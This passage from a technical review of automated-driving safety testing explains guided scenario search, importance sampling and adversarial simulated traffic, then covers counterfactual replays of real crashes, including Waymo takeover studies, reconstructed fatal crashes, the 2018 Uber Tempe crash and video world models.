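- the other car's average deceleration, from 0.05 to 1.85 metres per second squared

Dividing these ranges into steps gave 60,480 concrete scenarios. Most of the runs combine values from different crashes, so they are forward hypotheticals, although Zhou calls them counterfactual simulations.

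Each run's score was its lowest TTC. A crash scored zero, and anything above 2 seconds counted as free of risk. After each run, the software changed one parameter by a random amount, moved to a nearby untried scenario, and ran it. It always accepted a more dangerous scenario as the next starting point. It accepted a safer one with probability exp(−Δ/T), where Δ is the rise in the lowest TTC and T is a "temperature" that falls during the search. For a rise of half a second, the probability is 61% when T is 1 but only 0.7% when T is 0.1, so the search accepts safer scenarios less often as it proceeds. The software also learned which kinds of change tended to produce danger and chose those more often.

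Zhou compared this search with a simpler version of itself, with a genetic algorithm (which combines and mutates the most dangerous scenarios found so far) and with random selection:

| Method | Runs ending in a crash | Runs free of risk | Share of all known crash scenarios that it found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou's search | 23.0% | 16.0% | 96.8% |
| Simpler version | 13.6% | 48.8% | 78.1% |
| Genetic algorithm | 13.5% | 43.1% | 77.3% |
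| Random selection | 4.4% | 81.3% | 25.1% |

The search was clearly better at finding crashes, but the 96.8% probably overstates its coverage. It is a share of the crash scenarios that at least one of the four methods found, and there may be others. Only the random runs allow an estimate of how many were missed. In them, 4.37% of scenarios ended in a crash, so the full set of 60,480 should contain about 2,640 crash scenarios. The four methods together found about 1,920, so the best one found roughly 70% of the likely total. (The reported percentages are consistent only if Zhou's search made about 8,070 runs, not the stated 11,000.)

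The percentages in the table are not crash rates for real roads. The same software crashed in 23% or 4% of the runs, depending only on how the tester chose the scenarios. Even in the random runs, every combination of speed and distance is equally likely, within ranges taken from crashes. *TeraSim* (2025), a paper on a traffic simulator from the University of Michigan, argues more generally that predefined scenarios cannot give a reliable crash rate because they do not follow the distribution of real traffic.

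Zhou's search also cannot find failures outside its parameter ranges. The car ahead has an average deceleration of at most about 1.85 metres per second squared, which is gentle, so the results do not show how Apollo responds to an emergency stop by the car ahead.

### Importance sampling

To estimate a rate without waiting for rare events, a tester can make them more frequent on purpose and then correct for having done so. Statisticians call this importance sampling. Write x for everything that defines a cut-in (gap, speeds, road surface), f(x) for its probability in real traffic, and I(x) for the outcome, which is 1 if the ADS crashes and 0 if it does not. The probability of a crash per cut-in is

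γ = ∫ I(x) f(x) dx.

Plain sampling draws cut-ins from f and counts the crashes. Now choose another distribution, f\*, in which dangerous cut-ins are common, and multiply and divide by it:

γ = ∫ I(x) [f(x) / f\*(x)] f\*(x) dx.

The value of γ has not changed. But the second formula describes a different experiment, in which the tester draws cut-ins from f\* and counts each crash as f(x)/f\*(x) of a crash instead of as one. With w(x) for that ratio, the estimate from n runs is

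γ̂ = (1/n) Σ I(xᵢ) w(xᵢ).

This works only if f\* gives some probability to every cut-in that could occur in traffic and end in a crash, because a situation that the tester never draws adds nothing to the estimate, however large its weight would have been.

Suppose that critical gaps occur in 1 of 10,000 cut-ins and that the tester samples them half the time. In 1,000 runs, the ADS crashes 50 times, always at a critical gap:

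| Kind of cut-in | Share in traffic | Share in the test | Weight | Runs | Crashes | Weighted crashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critical gap | 0.0001 | 0.5 | 0.0002 | 500 | 50 | 0.01 |
| Any other gap | 0.9999 | 0.5 | 1.9998 | 500 | 0 | 0 |

Dividing the 0.01 weighted crashes by 1,000 runs gives a rate of 0.00001, or 1 crash in 100,000 cut-ins. Without the weights, the estimate would be 50 crashes in 1,000 runs, a rate 5,000 times too high.

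Zhao, Lam and colleagues (2016), in *Accelerated Evaluation of Automated Vehicles Safety in Lane Change Scenarios*, derive how many runs each method needs. To know the rate to within a fraction β of its value, with z set by the confidence level (1.96 for 95%), plain sampling needs

n ≥ (z²/β²) × (1 − γ)/γ,

while importance sampling needs

n ≥ (z²/β²) × (E[I w²]/γ² − 1),

where E is the average over the test's own distribution. In the example, E[I w²] is 0.05 × 0.0002², or 2 × 10⁻⁹, and γ² is 10⁻¹⁰, so the last factor is 19. For plain sampling it is 99,999. The 1,000 weighted runs fix the rate to within about 27% at 95% confidence, and plain sampling would need about 5.3 million runs to do the same.

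In theory, one run could be enough to estimate the crash probability γ. If the sampling distribution f\* contained only the cut-ins that end in a crash, in their natural proportions, every run would crash and every weight would equal γ. But nobody can build that distribution without already knowing γ. The reduction in runs comes from the tester's knowledge of which cut-ins lead to crashes, and it is lost if that knowledge is wrong.

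The estimate in this example can be wrong in a way that its error margin does not show. Suppose that the ADS also crashes in 1 of 100,000 ordinary cut-ins, perhaps because of a software fault unrelated to the gap. The true rate is now 2 in 100,000, but 500 ordinary runs have only a 0.5% chance of including such a crash, so the tester will almost always report half the true rate. If one does occur, its weight of nearly 2 raises the estimate to about 200 in 100,000. The method is "unbiased", meaning that its estimates average out to the true rate over many repetitions, but almost every individual estimate is wrong. An assessor should therefore ask how many runs covered ordinary conditions and what the largest weights were.

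A wrong traffic model causes a different error. If critical gaps really occur in 3 of 10,000 cut-ins, the correct weight is 0.0006 and the true rate is 3 in 100,000. A tester who uses 0.0002 will estimate a third of that rate, and more runs will make the estimate more precise but no closer to the true rate. *Unveiling Uniform Shifted Power Law in Stochastic Human and Autonomous Driving Behavior* (2025) compares crash rates simulated with two models of how drivers vary their acceleration. With a bell curve, which makes extreme manoeuvres very rare, the simulated rate was significantly too low. With a power law, which allows more of them, it did not differ significantly from the real rate. Both models might look reasonable in everyday traffic, where extreme manoeuvres hardly matter.

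A tester can't simply attach importance sampling weights to the failures from a guided search afterwards, because calculating each weight requires the probability with which the tester chose that case. In Zhou's search, that probability depends on everything that happened earlier, and nobody calculated it. The tester can instead use the failures to design f\* and then draw a fresh sample from it.

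Zhao and colleagues estimated how often cut-ins would lead to crashes with an automated vehicle. From 403,581 lane changes recorded in Michigan, they kept the roughly 174,000 in which the gap was closing, and fitted distributions to the gap and the time to collision. They then simulated an automated vehicle with cruise control and emergency braking. They ran 500 lane changes at a time, shifted the sampling distribution towards those that had ended in a crash, and repeated the process. With the final distribution, they needed about 4,000 simulated miles to estimate the crash rate, compared with 47 million miles of ordinary driving.

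That comparison overstates the benefit of importance sampling, because part of the saving comes from leaving out the miles between lane changes. The study's figures for near misses, or "conflicts", separate the two effects. The distance fell by a factor of about 2,800, but the number of simulated lane changes fell only from 5,900 to 364, a factor of 16. Importance sampling saves more for crashes, which are rarer. Zhao and colleagues also object to judging vehicles by their worst case alone. Worst-case testing exposes weaknesses but ignores how likely the worst case is, so it may not compare two designs fairly.

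### Adversarial traffic

A cut-in has only a few parameters, but a drive through traffic involves hundreds of decisions by other drivers. If the tester changes the probability of every decision, the weight becomes a product of hundreds of ratios, and a few enormous weights soon dominate the result. Feng, Yan and colleagues (2021), in *Intelligent driving intelligence test for autonomous vehicles with naturalistic and adversarial environment*, avoid this by changing the behaviour of at most one vehicle at a time, and only at moments when it could cause a crash. In each simulated second, their software takes four steps:

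1. For every manoeuvre open to a nearby vehicle, it multiplies the probability that a real driver would make the manoeuvre by the estimated probability that a crash with the tested vehicle would follow.
2. It adds up these products for each vehicle and selects the one with the highest total as the challenger. If every total is zero, all vehicles drive normally.
3. It draws the challenger's manoeuvre partly from normal driving and partly in proportion to the products from step 1. The other vehicles still drive normally.
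4. It multiplies the weight of the run by the manoeuvre's normal probability divided by its probability in the test.

If a real driver would pull out in 1 of 1,000 such moments and the test raises that to 1 in 2, a run in which the challenger pulls out has its weight multiplied by 0.002. Because step 1 includes the normal probability, the challenger does only things that real drivers sometimes do. The software changed fewer than 2% of the manoeuvres near the tested vehicle.

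To estimate the probability of a crash in step 1, the software needs a stand-in for the tested vehicle, because the vehicle's own software is usually secret. Feng and colleagues used standard formulas for following another vehicle and changing lanes. A poor stand-in makes the test less efficient but does not bias the result, because the challenger still has some chance of making any normal manoeuvre.

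The tests used two simulated automated vehicles on a motorway. Estimating the accident rate to the same precision took about 500 times fewer runs with adversarial traffic than with normal traffic for one vehicle, and about 6,000 times fewer for the other. The safer vehicle had an accident in 4.6% of its 400-metre runs in adversarial traffic. After weighting, its rate was one accident in 1.54 million miles, or about one in 6 million runs, so the unweighted figure was too high by a factor of nearly 300,000.

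The weighted figure still depends on the traffic model, in which no driver could brake harder than 4 metres per second squared. Real drivers can brake about twice as hard on a dry road. Both kinds of simulation leave out any accidents that result from this harder braking, so their close agreement does not show that the rate would hold on a real motorway.

In 2023 the same research group replaced the challenger's fixed rules with a trained neural network. Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error, but almost every trial in traffic is uneventful, so the program learns little. The group's "dense" version removes the uneventful stretches and trains only on dangerous moments, such as another driver running a red light. Michigan Engineering's *Simulated terrible drivers cut the time and cost of AV testing* (2023) reported a 99.99% reduction in test miles. The group also drove real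 automated vehicles among virtual traffic on two test tracks. *Adaptive Testing Environment Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2024) addressed the weakness of the stand-in by learning where it and the tested vehicle differ most in safety, which again made testing more efficient.

### The Michigan assessment of October 2026

A two-part study by Liu and colleagues is the most complete use of these ideas so far. Part I describes a procedure for independent assessors, and Part II applies it to Autoware.Universe, an open-source ADS. The procedure consists of a Behavioral Competency Test, which resembles a driving licence test, and a Driving Intelligence Test, which estimates a crash rate. Both tests treat the ADS as a black box.

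The Behavioral Competency Test covers 14 skills needed in town, such as responding to a cut-in or joining a roundabout. For the cut-in, Liu and colleagues took 11,701 examples from recorded traffic to find which combinations of distance and relative speed occur. They then set these limits for the risk levels:

| Risk level | Deceleration needed in a cut-in (m/s²) | In the test? |
|---|---|---|
| Trivial | Up to 0.27 | No |
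| Low | 0.27–1.96 | Yes |
| Medium | 1.96–4.41 | Yes |
| High | 4.41–7.06 | Yes |
| Infeasible | Over 7.06 | No |

In the running example, the 12-metre cut-in would be a medium risk, and even the 60-metre cut-in would qualify for the test as a low risk.

The test contained 783 cases across the 14 skills, 36 of them cut-ins, and the ADS faced each case three times. A single collision in any run meant failing the skill. Passing, according to Liu and colleagues, demonstrates the skill with 95% confidence. That figure rests on an assumption that an ADS which passes one case will probably pass similar ones, with "similar" defined more narrowly for riskier cases. The assumption fails for an ADS with a fault at one particular distance, and the 95% would then mean little. ("Deciding when the evidence is enough and reporting it" covers confidence bounds that do not need this assumption.)

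Autoware passed 6 of the 14 skills. Liu and colleagues report these results for the other eight:

| What Autoware had to handle | Cases | Runs ending in a collision |
|---|---|---|
| A person crossing away from a crosswalk | 33 | 78.8% |
| An oncoming vehicle drifting into its lane | 51 | 71.2% |
| A vehicle turning left across its path | 99 | 55.6% |
| A vehicle joining a roundabout that it is already on | 74 | 45.9% |
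| Turning right | 37 | 32.4% |
| Joining a roundabout | 40 | 6.7% |
| A vehicle turning right into its path | 72 | 2.8% |
| Turning left across oncoming traffic | 91 | 2.6% |

The details are more useful to a developer than the pass mark. In 82 of the 102 roundabout runs that ended in a collision, Autoware reacted in time, within 1.5 seconds. But in 94% of those runs its braking averaged no more than 0.5 metres per second squared, which is barely noticeable. Two of the low-risk cases, which a test made up only of extreme cases would have left out, led to a collision every time because Autoware moved ahead of the other vehicle, then slowed almost to a stop and was hit from behind.

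Autoware sometimes passed a test without driving well. It avoided a collision in every cut-in but over-reacted in 81% of the runs, and the possible effects on a following vehicle were not tested because there was none. It also passed the test with a stopped vehicle partly blocking the lane, although in one case it cleared that vehicle by only about 24 centimetres.

The Driving Intelligence Test puts the ADS into continuous traffic. Liu and colleagues built a simulated copy of Mcity, the University of Michigan's test site, with traffic lights, roundabouts and a stretch of main road. To produce realistic crashes, they gave each simulated driver a small probability, at each step, of overlooking one of the six nearest vehicles for a while. They then adjusted the frequency of each kind of error until the mix of simulated crashes resembled the mix in crash records. The resulting traffic had 2.93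 crashes per million miles, compared with 3.00 in Michigan's records.

This agreement is encouraging, but it results partly from the tuning, so it is weaker evidence than a match with records not used in the tuning. An earlier model from the group, in *Learning naturalistic driving environment with statistical realism*, produced 1.25 crashes per 10,000 kilometres for a real roundabout, similarly close to the 1.21 in police records. Neither comparison shows that simulated drivers react realistically to an automated vehicle, which may brake when a person would not.

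Autoware drove about 3,500 laps with the adversarial method added. After weighting, it had 3.01 crashes per 1,000 miles, or one in about 330 miles. Michigan's drivers have one in about 330,000 miles, so Autoware crashed roughly 1,000 times as often. The comparison is somewhat unfair to Autoware because the simulator counts even the lightest contact, while many minor bumps never reach the official records, but this could hardly account for a factor of 1,000. The researchers also gave Autoware the exact positions of all other road users, so the rate excludes any crashes that would have happened because its sensors missed something. ("Checking that the simulation can be believed" deals with errors in simulated sensors and traffic.) The result doesn't apply to commercial robotaxis, since Liu and colleagues acknowledge that Autoware may not match systems such as Waymo's.

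A system this unsafe is also an easy test of the method. At one crash in 330 miles, 33,000 miles of plain simulation would contain about 100 crashes, enough for a usable estimate without weighting. Importance sampling matters most for an ADS that drives about as well as a person, which would have to drive about 33 million miles to have 100 crashes. The 2021 study is therefore still better evidence of the method's efficiency, because its vehicles were at least as safe as human drivers, although they were much simpler than a complete ADS.

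The laps also revealed unexpected faults. At a small roundabout, Autoware replanned its path around a vehicle that had edged into its way, then got stuck. This happened only when the two vehicles were in particular positions, so a fixed list of cases could easily have missed it. The developers corrected the fault after Liu and colleagues reported it. At a junction, Autoware stopped in the middle of a left turn on a green light to let another vehicle pass, although that vehicle faced a red light. Its prediction software did not account for traffic lights, a limitation already documented in the manual. In both cases the vehicle stopped without hitting anything, so a guided search that scored runs only by TTC, as Zhou's did, would have rated both runs as safe.

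Liu and colleagues also tried both tests on Mcity's real track to show that they are practical there. A Tesla Model 3 running version 12.5.5 of the Full Self-Driving software faced a dummy car turning left across its path and a dummy child stepping into the road, each on a low robotic platform that a car can drive over. The Tesla passed all ten cases. Both situations were among those Autoware failed most often in simulation, but five cases of each, at 20 miles per hour, are too few to certify the Tesla or rank the two systems.

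For the Driving Intelligence Test, the researchers drove a Lincoln fitted with Autoware around the empty track while a computer supplied virtual traffic. The car crashed several times, as it had in simulation. In one crash, it was crossing a junction on a green light when a virtual car ran the red light from the side. The Lincoln slowed but still hit it. Liu and colleagues count this against Autoware because a more cautious response could have avoided the collision, and crash rates include such collisions regardless of fault.

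## Replaying a recorded event with one thing changed

After a real crash or near miss, an assessor can change one thing in the recorded event and estimate how it would have ended, rather than generate a hypothetical event through guided search or random sampling. The method follows Pearl's three steps: infer the hidden circumstances, make the change, and recompute the outcome. The assessor still has to make several choices that the recording doesn't settle, and a different choice can change the estimated outcome from a collision to a near miss.

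### Setting up the replay

A replay takes six steps:

1. The tester reconstructs the event, working out where every road user was, how fast each was moving and what the road was like. An ADS log supplies most of this. For an ordinary crash there may be only a police report and some photographs.
2. The tester chooses the change, which may be a different driver, a different software version or a different action by another road user.
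3. The tester chooses the moment of divergence. Up to that moment the replay follows the recording exactly.
4. The tester decides how the other road users react. They can repeat their recorded movements or follow a model of human behaviour.
5. The simulator runs the event in a closed loop, several times if the software does not behave identically each time.
6. The tester reports the spread of outcomes over all the plausible reconstructions and reactions.

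Suppose the assessor replays the recorded cut-in with a gap of 12 metres instead of 20. The table varies one choice at a time, and the speeds in the results are speed differences at impact:

| Choice | One setting | Result | Another setting | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction of the road | Wet, braking limited to 5 m/s² | Hits the car at 4.5 m/s | Dry, 8 m/s² available | Clear by 1.75 m |
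| Software version (wet road) | Brakes after 0.4 s | Hits the car at 4.5 m/s | Brakes after 0.1 s | Clear by 1 m |
| Moment of divergence (wet road) | When the other car crosses the lane marking | Hits the car at 4.5 m/s | One second earlier, with the ADS slowing gently | Clear by 3.4 m |
| Reaction of a driver 13 m behind (dry road) | Brakes at 5 m/s², as recorded | Runs into the ADS vehicle | Brakes at 8 m/s², like the ADS | 3 m left |

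The earlier start helps because the other car is already drifting towards the marking. If the ADS responds to the drift by slowing at 2 metres per second squared for one second, it adds a metre to the gap and cuts the closing speed from 10 to 8 metres per second. Even with another 0.4 seconds of delay, it needs only 9.6 of the 13 metres. For this run, "a 12-metre cut-in" has to mean the gap there would have been if the ADS had held its speed.

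The main weakness of the method is that recorded road users do not react to what the tester changes. In the real event, the following driver started braking one second after the ADS, just as hard, and ended up 3 metres behind it. In the replay the ADS brakes harder, but the recorded driver brakes as before and runs into it. A real driver would probably have braked harder too. Testers can use modelled road users that react to the change, but the model may be wrong, for instance because the real driver was looking at a phone.

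### What a safety driver prevented

In 2019 Waymo's test vehicles drove 6.1 million miles around Phoenix, Arizona, with a trained operator at the wheel. An operator who takes over in time can prevent a crash, so a count of real collisions overstates the software's safety. Schwall and colleagues corrected for this by simulating what the automated driving system would have done if the operator had not taken over.

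The simulator started from the vehicle's recorded position, speed and acceleration, gave the automated driving system the recorded sensor data, and computed the path the system would have taken. It then compared this path with the recorded positions of all other road users. The researchers replaced another road user's recorded movement with a model of human collision avoidance only if the two overlapped. The modelled person notices something unexpected and, after a response time, brakes or swerves within human limits.

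Schwall and colleagues give an example in which the ADS slows for a pedestrian near a crossing. The operator sees that the pedestrian is not going to cross, takes over and returns to the original speed, so the driver behind has no reason to brake. In a simple replay without the takeover, the simulated vehicle keeps slowing down and the driver behind, who still does not brake, hits it. The human model removes this false collision by letting the driver behind brake.

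More than 99.9% of the takeovers led to no contact in simulation. In 27 cases, the simulated ADS touched another road user that the operator had avoided, and in two real contacts the outcome would have been moderately worse without the operator. The total, which also covers the other real contacts and 65,000 driverless miles, was 47 contacts, compared with 20 that actually occurred. None of the 47 was likely to cause severe injuries.

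The procedure is better at removing false collisions than at finding missed ones. Suppose another driver swerved because the operator braked. Without the braking, that driver might have gone straight on, but the replay keeps the swerve. It therefore finds no overlap between the vehicles, records no contact and never runs the human model. Schwall and colleagues acknowledge that some events without simulated contact could have been collisions in reality, for example if the other driver had been distracted.

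A single assumption about how another person behaves can also determine whether a simulation ends in a serious collision. In one event, a car was coming the wrong way down the vehicle's lane at night. The simulated ADS stopped, and the researchers assumed from the circumstances that the other driver was too impaired or tired to react, so the car struck the stationary vehicle at 29 mph. If they had assumed that the driver would steer away, this collision, one of the eight most severe events in the study, would not have occurred. In another case, a driver swerved in front of the vehicle and braked hard for no visible reason. The ADS braked fully and touched the car at 1 mph, so a slightly larger gap would have prevented contact. The researchers used models that produce one response to each situation, but they suggest assigning probabilities to several possible responses.

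Waymo ran every replay with the software that had been driving at the time. It had already used the 2019 takeovers to improve later versions, so testing those versions on the same events would have overstated their performance. The results therefore describe a system that is now seven years old. Driverless service has no takeovers to replay, and Waymo's 2026 comparison with human drivers can use real crashes.

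### Putting the system into other people's crashes

Test fleets encounter few deadly situations, but crash archives contain many. In *Waymo Simulated Driving Behavior in Reconstructed Fatal Crashes*, Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues (2021) started with all 107 fatal crashes recorded from 2008 to 2017 in Chandler, Arizona, a city that overlaps Waymo's service area. They excluded crashes with missing records, unsuitable vehicles or roads outside the ODD, which left 72. An outside engineering firm reconstructed these crashes without knowing who would use the results or why. Waymo's February 2021 software then replaced one driver at a time in 91 simulations.

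Changing the driver also changes the timing. If the original driver was going 20 mph over the speed limit, an ADS that obeys the limit reaches the junction later and may miss the other car by luck, which would not show whether it can avoid a collision. The researchers therefore worked out where the two vehicles would have met if neither had taken evasive action. They timed the approach of the ADS so that it would reach the same conflict if it did not react to the other vehicle, and started it far enough back that the other vehicle was outside sensor range. From there the ADS drove normally. This alignment makes the test more informative about emergency responses, but the replay does not show whether the ADS would have been in the conflict at all.

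The other party never reacted in these runs, even if the real person had braked. Scanlon and colleagues call this generally conservative, because people often try to avoid a crash at the last moment. This is reasonable for the two vehicles in the conflict. However, police reports seldom describe the surrounding traffic, so most runs had none, and an ADS that stopped abruptly was unlikely to be penalised for surprising a driver behind.

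The researchers separated the initiator, whose unexpected action began the crash, from the responder, who had to deal with it:

| Driver replaced by the ADS | Runs | Collision avoided | Less severe | Unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initiator | 52 | 52 | 0 | 0 |
| Responder | 39 | 32 | 4 | 3 |

The initiator result is less impressive than it looks, because the original drivers had drifted out of their lanes, run red lights or turned across traffic, and an ADS that obeys the rules and keeps to its lane will not repeat those errors. It may make errors that no human driver makes, which a collection of human crashes cannot reveal, as Scanlon and colleagues point out.

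The responder runs are a better test. In the three unchanged cases, another vehicle hit the ADS vehicle from behind, and the ADS vehicle had little or no chance to escape. In the four less severe cases, another vehicle turned left across the ADS vehicle's path at the last moment. The estimated risk of serious injury fell in all four, but by very different proportions, from 48% to 37% in one case and from 11% to 0.7% in another.

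The researchers ran each case five times and reported the worst result. In every case, either all five runs ended in a collision or none did. The software therefore behaved consistently, but every run used the same reconstruction, so the repeats did not test whether the reconstruction was accurate. Where the timing of a traffic light was unknown, the researchers tried several possibilities, half a second apart. They did not vary the vehicles' speeds and positions in the same way, although they acknowledge that some collisions were avoided by small margins.

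The comparison with the original drivers is also unfair to people. The sample contains only crashes, so it leaves out human responders who avoided a collision in similar situations and left no record. Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues (2026), in *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System*, addressed this by also putting a model of an unimpaired, attentive human into the Chandler reconstructions ("Deciding what counts as a pass" explains such models). In 16 conflicts, the ADS prevented 12 collisions and reduced the risk of serious injury by 93%. The human model prevented 10 and reduced the risk by 84%.

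The gap between the ADS and a good human driver is therefore much smaller than the 2021 results suggest, and it comes from two cases. The paper appeared in April 2026, but its results may not come from new software. In the 2021 study, 12 of the avoided responder collisions required an urgent manoeuvre, and 4 other collisions were made less severe but not avoided. That also gives 12 out of 16, so the two papers may well report the same runs.

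### Testing whether a repair would have worked

After a crash, investigators may want to know whether the developer's corrections would have prevented it. On 18 March 2018 an Uber test vehicle killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Vehicle Automation Report* reconstructs what the software did.

Radar detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact. The software then classified her variously as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. Each time the classification changed, it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not determine that she was crossing the road. It detected the danger 1.2 seconds before impact, then waited a second before braking, a delay Uber had built in to guard against false alarms. The vehicle hit her at 39 mph.

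Uber later removed the delay and made the software keep an object's earlier positions even if the classification changed. When investigators asked what difference the changes would have made, the company ran the crash data through its September 2018 software. Uber reported that the new version would have correctly classified the woman from about 88 metres away, 4.5 seconds before the original time of impact, and started braking more than 4 seconds before that time.

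At 45 mph, or about 20 metres per second, a vehicle travels 80 metres in 4 seconds. It can stop in that distance by braking at 2.5 metres per second squared, far below the 7 that Uber allowed. If the reported detection is right, the new software could have prevented the death without an emergency stop.

Recorded sensor data is well suited to questions about detection. Until the simulated vehicle brakes, it follows the same path as the real one, so its sensors would have received the same signals. After it brakes, the recording no longer shows the scene from the simulated vehicle's position. Conclusions about detection are therefore more reliable than conclusions about what the vehicle would have done in the final seconds.

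The simulation is weaker evidence about how safe the new software was in general. Uber ran it, and its engineers had rewritten the software with this crash in mind. Waymo avoided the same problem in its takeover study by using the original software. The September version also contained several other changes, so the run does not show which changes mattered. An assessor with access to the software could find out by adding them to the old version one at a time. The assessor could also vary the woman's walking speed and starting point to test whether the repair works in similar situations, and would need to check for needless braking. Uber reported no increase in false alarms, but by then it was testing at no more than 25 mph.

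A replay could instead have simulated an attentive operator. The NTSB found that the probable cause of the crash was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the ADS because she was distracted by her phone. The replay would test that finding, but it would not show whether the software could drive safely without an operator.

### Separating avoidable from unavoidable failures

An automated search can produce hundreds of simulated collisions, some of which no vehicle could have avoided. In *Discovering Avoidable Planner Failures of Autonomous Vehicles using Counterfactual Analysis*, Nishiyama, Ynocente Castro and colleagues (2020) separated the avoidable collisions from the unavoidable ones. They tested a planner, the part of an ADS that decides how to move, in two junction scenes with two other vehicles. After each collision, they reset the simulation to 2 seconds earlier, an interval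 based on human reaction times, and continued it with a changed planner.

The researchers first used software to try 100 combinations of the planner's three settings, which governed how it slowed down and how wide an area ahead it watched. If any combination avoided the collision, they classed the failure as avoidable by that planner. If none did, they replaced the planner with a different controller, which evaluated 30 random actions at each step and took the one with the lowest estimated chance of leading to a failure. If this controller avoided the collision, they classed the failure as avoidable, though not by adjusting the original planner. They classed the remaining failures as unavoidable.

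They ran 15,000 tests for each combination of scene and traffic. In "similar" traffic the other vehicles drove in much the same way from test to test, and in "varied" traffic their behaviour differed more:

| Scene and traffic | Collisions | Avoidable with other settings | Avoidable only with the other controller | Unavoidable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oncoming vehicle turns across, similar | 100 | 52 | 20 | 28 |
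| Oncoming vehicle turns across, varied | 153 | 75 | 63 | 15 |
| Vehicle crosses from the side, similar | 23 | 12 | 0 | 11 |
| Vehicle crosses from the side, varied | 235 | 102 | 53 | 80 |

About half the collisions could have been avoided with other settings, so the developer can start by looking at those. In one case, the vehicle ahead stopped while turning. The planner braked, then accelerated into the stopped vehicle because it was monitoring too narrow an angle. A wider angle would have prevented the crash, but might have affected the planner's behaviour in other situations.

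"Unavoidable" here means that neither alternative avoided the collision, though a better controller might have. The label also depends on how far back the simulator goes. In the 12-metre cut-in on a wet road, the collision comes 1.5 seconds after the other car crosses the marking. If the simulator restarts 2 seconds before the collision, the new controller has half a second before the crossing. Braking at once keeps it about 7 metres clear, so the collision counts as avoidable. If the simulator restarts only 1 second before the collision, the vehicle is already braking as hard as the road allows, and the collision counts as unavoidable unless the new controller can steer around the other car.

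Both answers are correct, but they give the ADS different degrees of responsibility. To avoid a collision in the 2-second version, the controller has to react while the other car is still in its own lane. A short window can also leave out earlier mistakes, such as driving too fast for the rain, so an assessor should try several window lengths before dismissing a failure.

The percentages themselves will not apply to a motorway. The test vehicles drove at no more than 2 metres per second and could brake at 1 metre per second squared, so 2 seconds was just enough time to stop. From 25 metres per second, a vehicle braking at 8 metres per second squared needs more than 3 seconds to stop.

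Nishiyama and colleagues had a major advantage over anyone who replays a real crash, because computer programs controlled the other vehicles. When the simulator returned to an earlier moment with a new planner, it ran those programs again, so the other vehicles responded to the new planner exactly as they would have the first time. A recording of a real road contains the other drivers' movements but not the rules by which they chose them.

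### Changing what the other driver does

If nobody knows how another driver would have reacted, the tester can try several reactions and see whether the result depends on them. Hart and Knoll did this when checking a learned merging program, using accelerations of −2, 0 and 2 metres per second squared for the neighbouring vehicle. They deliberately kept the neighbour's replacement behaviour from responding to the tested vehicle, because otherwise it would be hard to tell which vehicle had caused a change in the outcome.

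The strictest version of the check worked best. It let the program act only if none of the simulated copies of the traffic ended in a collision. With this rule, the program was in control 76% of the time, and there were no collisions in 250 test episodes. At 95% confidence, this shows only that the true collision rate is below about 1.2% per episode, and a rate of 1.2% would still be far too high for a public road.

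The same three behaviours can be used on the recorded cut-in. Again the gap is 12 metres and the ADS brakes after 0.4 seconds, and the other driver's behaviour changes at the moment the ADS starts braking:

| What the other driver does | Wet road | Dry road |
|---|---|---|
| Brakes at 2 m/s² | Collision at 7.2 m/s | Collision at 2 m/s |
| Holds speed, as recorded | Collision at 4.5 m/s | Clear by 1.75 m |
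| Accelerates at 2 m/s² | Clear by 0.9 m | Clear by 3 m |

On either road surface, whether there is a collision depends on the other driver's reaction. A tester who picked one cell of this table could support either conclusion. To report the spread instead, the assessor has to weight each possibility. Suppose the road was equally likely to be wet or dry, and the other driver had a 20% chance of braking, a 50% chance of holding speed and a 30% chance of accelerating, regardless of the surface. The probability of a collision is then 45%, made up of 10% at 7.2 metres per second, 25% at 4.5 and 10% at 2. If the chance of a wet road rises to 80%, the probability of a collision rises to 60%. The report should give the weights next to the result so that a reader who disagrees with them can recalculate it.

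The length of the replay also matters. The three collisions in the table happen 1.3 to 1.7 seconds after the other car crosses the marking. If the replay started at the crossing and lasted only one second, the length Hart and Knoll use, it would show no collision in any of the six cases.

Hart and Knoll's method can also reveal whether the ADS took the other vehicle into account. They measured how far each vehicle's position differed from its position in the unchanged run. The learned program responded to all its neighbours, while the conventional cars responded only to the vehicle directly ahead. If an ADS drives the same way whether the car cutting in brakes or accelerates, the assessor has good reason to ask whether that car affects its decisions.

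### Learned video models as replay tools

Reconstructing an event by hand takes expert work. A driving world model might reduce that work by generating new video from a recording and a changed path. Zhang and colleagues mention a Waymo model from February 2026 that simulates a recorded drive along a different route. In their own August 2026 benchmark, they test two other models, Vista and DrivingWorld, and show how such a model can produce a convincing video of the wrong event.

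The cases start from 72 arrangements of vehicles in three simulated towns. Each case has three matched runs: the recorded event, the true counterfactual, and the changed action without the event. Each run lasts 2.5 seconds. The first 1.5 seconds are the same in all three, and the model has to generate the final second. In the run without the event, the other vehicle is still there but stays in its lane, keeps its speed or keeps waiting in a side street.

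The main score compares the generated video with the two possible answers. Write P for the true counterfactual, U for the run without the event, Ŷ for the model's video and s for the similarity of two videos, as measured by an image-recognition network. The model's preference for the right answer is

Δ(Ŷ) = s(Ŷ, P) − s(Ŷ, U),

and the recovered fraction is

(Δ(Ŷ) − Δ(U)) / (Δ(P) − Δ(U)).

Suppose the two reference videos, P and U, have a similarity of 0.92, and the model's video has a similarity of 0.90 to P and 0.94 to U. Then Δ(Ŷ) is −0.04, Δ(P) is 0.08 and Δ(U) is −0.08, so the recovered fraction is 0.04/0.16, or 0.25. A fraction of 0.5 would mean the video was equally close to P and U.

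Zhang and colleagues calculated the score with two different recognition networks. The results depend on the type of event:

| Event | Cases | Vista | DrivingWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| A car emerges from a side street | 60 | 0.25–0.29 | 0.23–0.25 |
| A car cuts in | 45 | 0.38–0.45 | 0.28–0.39 |
| The car ahead brakes | 81 | 0.41–0.50 | 0.23–0.37 |

The side-street cases are the clearest test because the event first appears after the shared history ends. In the published example, neither model showed the emerging car. The score is less reliable for braking because the car ahead looks larger whether it brakes or the automated vehicle accelerates.

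The correction, which carries the recorded footage over to the new camera position, also made the images more accurate. As measured by LPIPS, a standard score for the visual difference between two images, their average distance from the true counterfactual fell from 0.423 to 0.169 for Vista and from 0.291 to 0.211 for DrivingWorld. The models had not changed, so the improvement came from using the recording.

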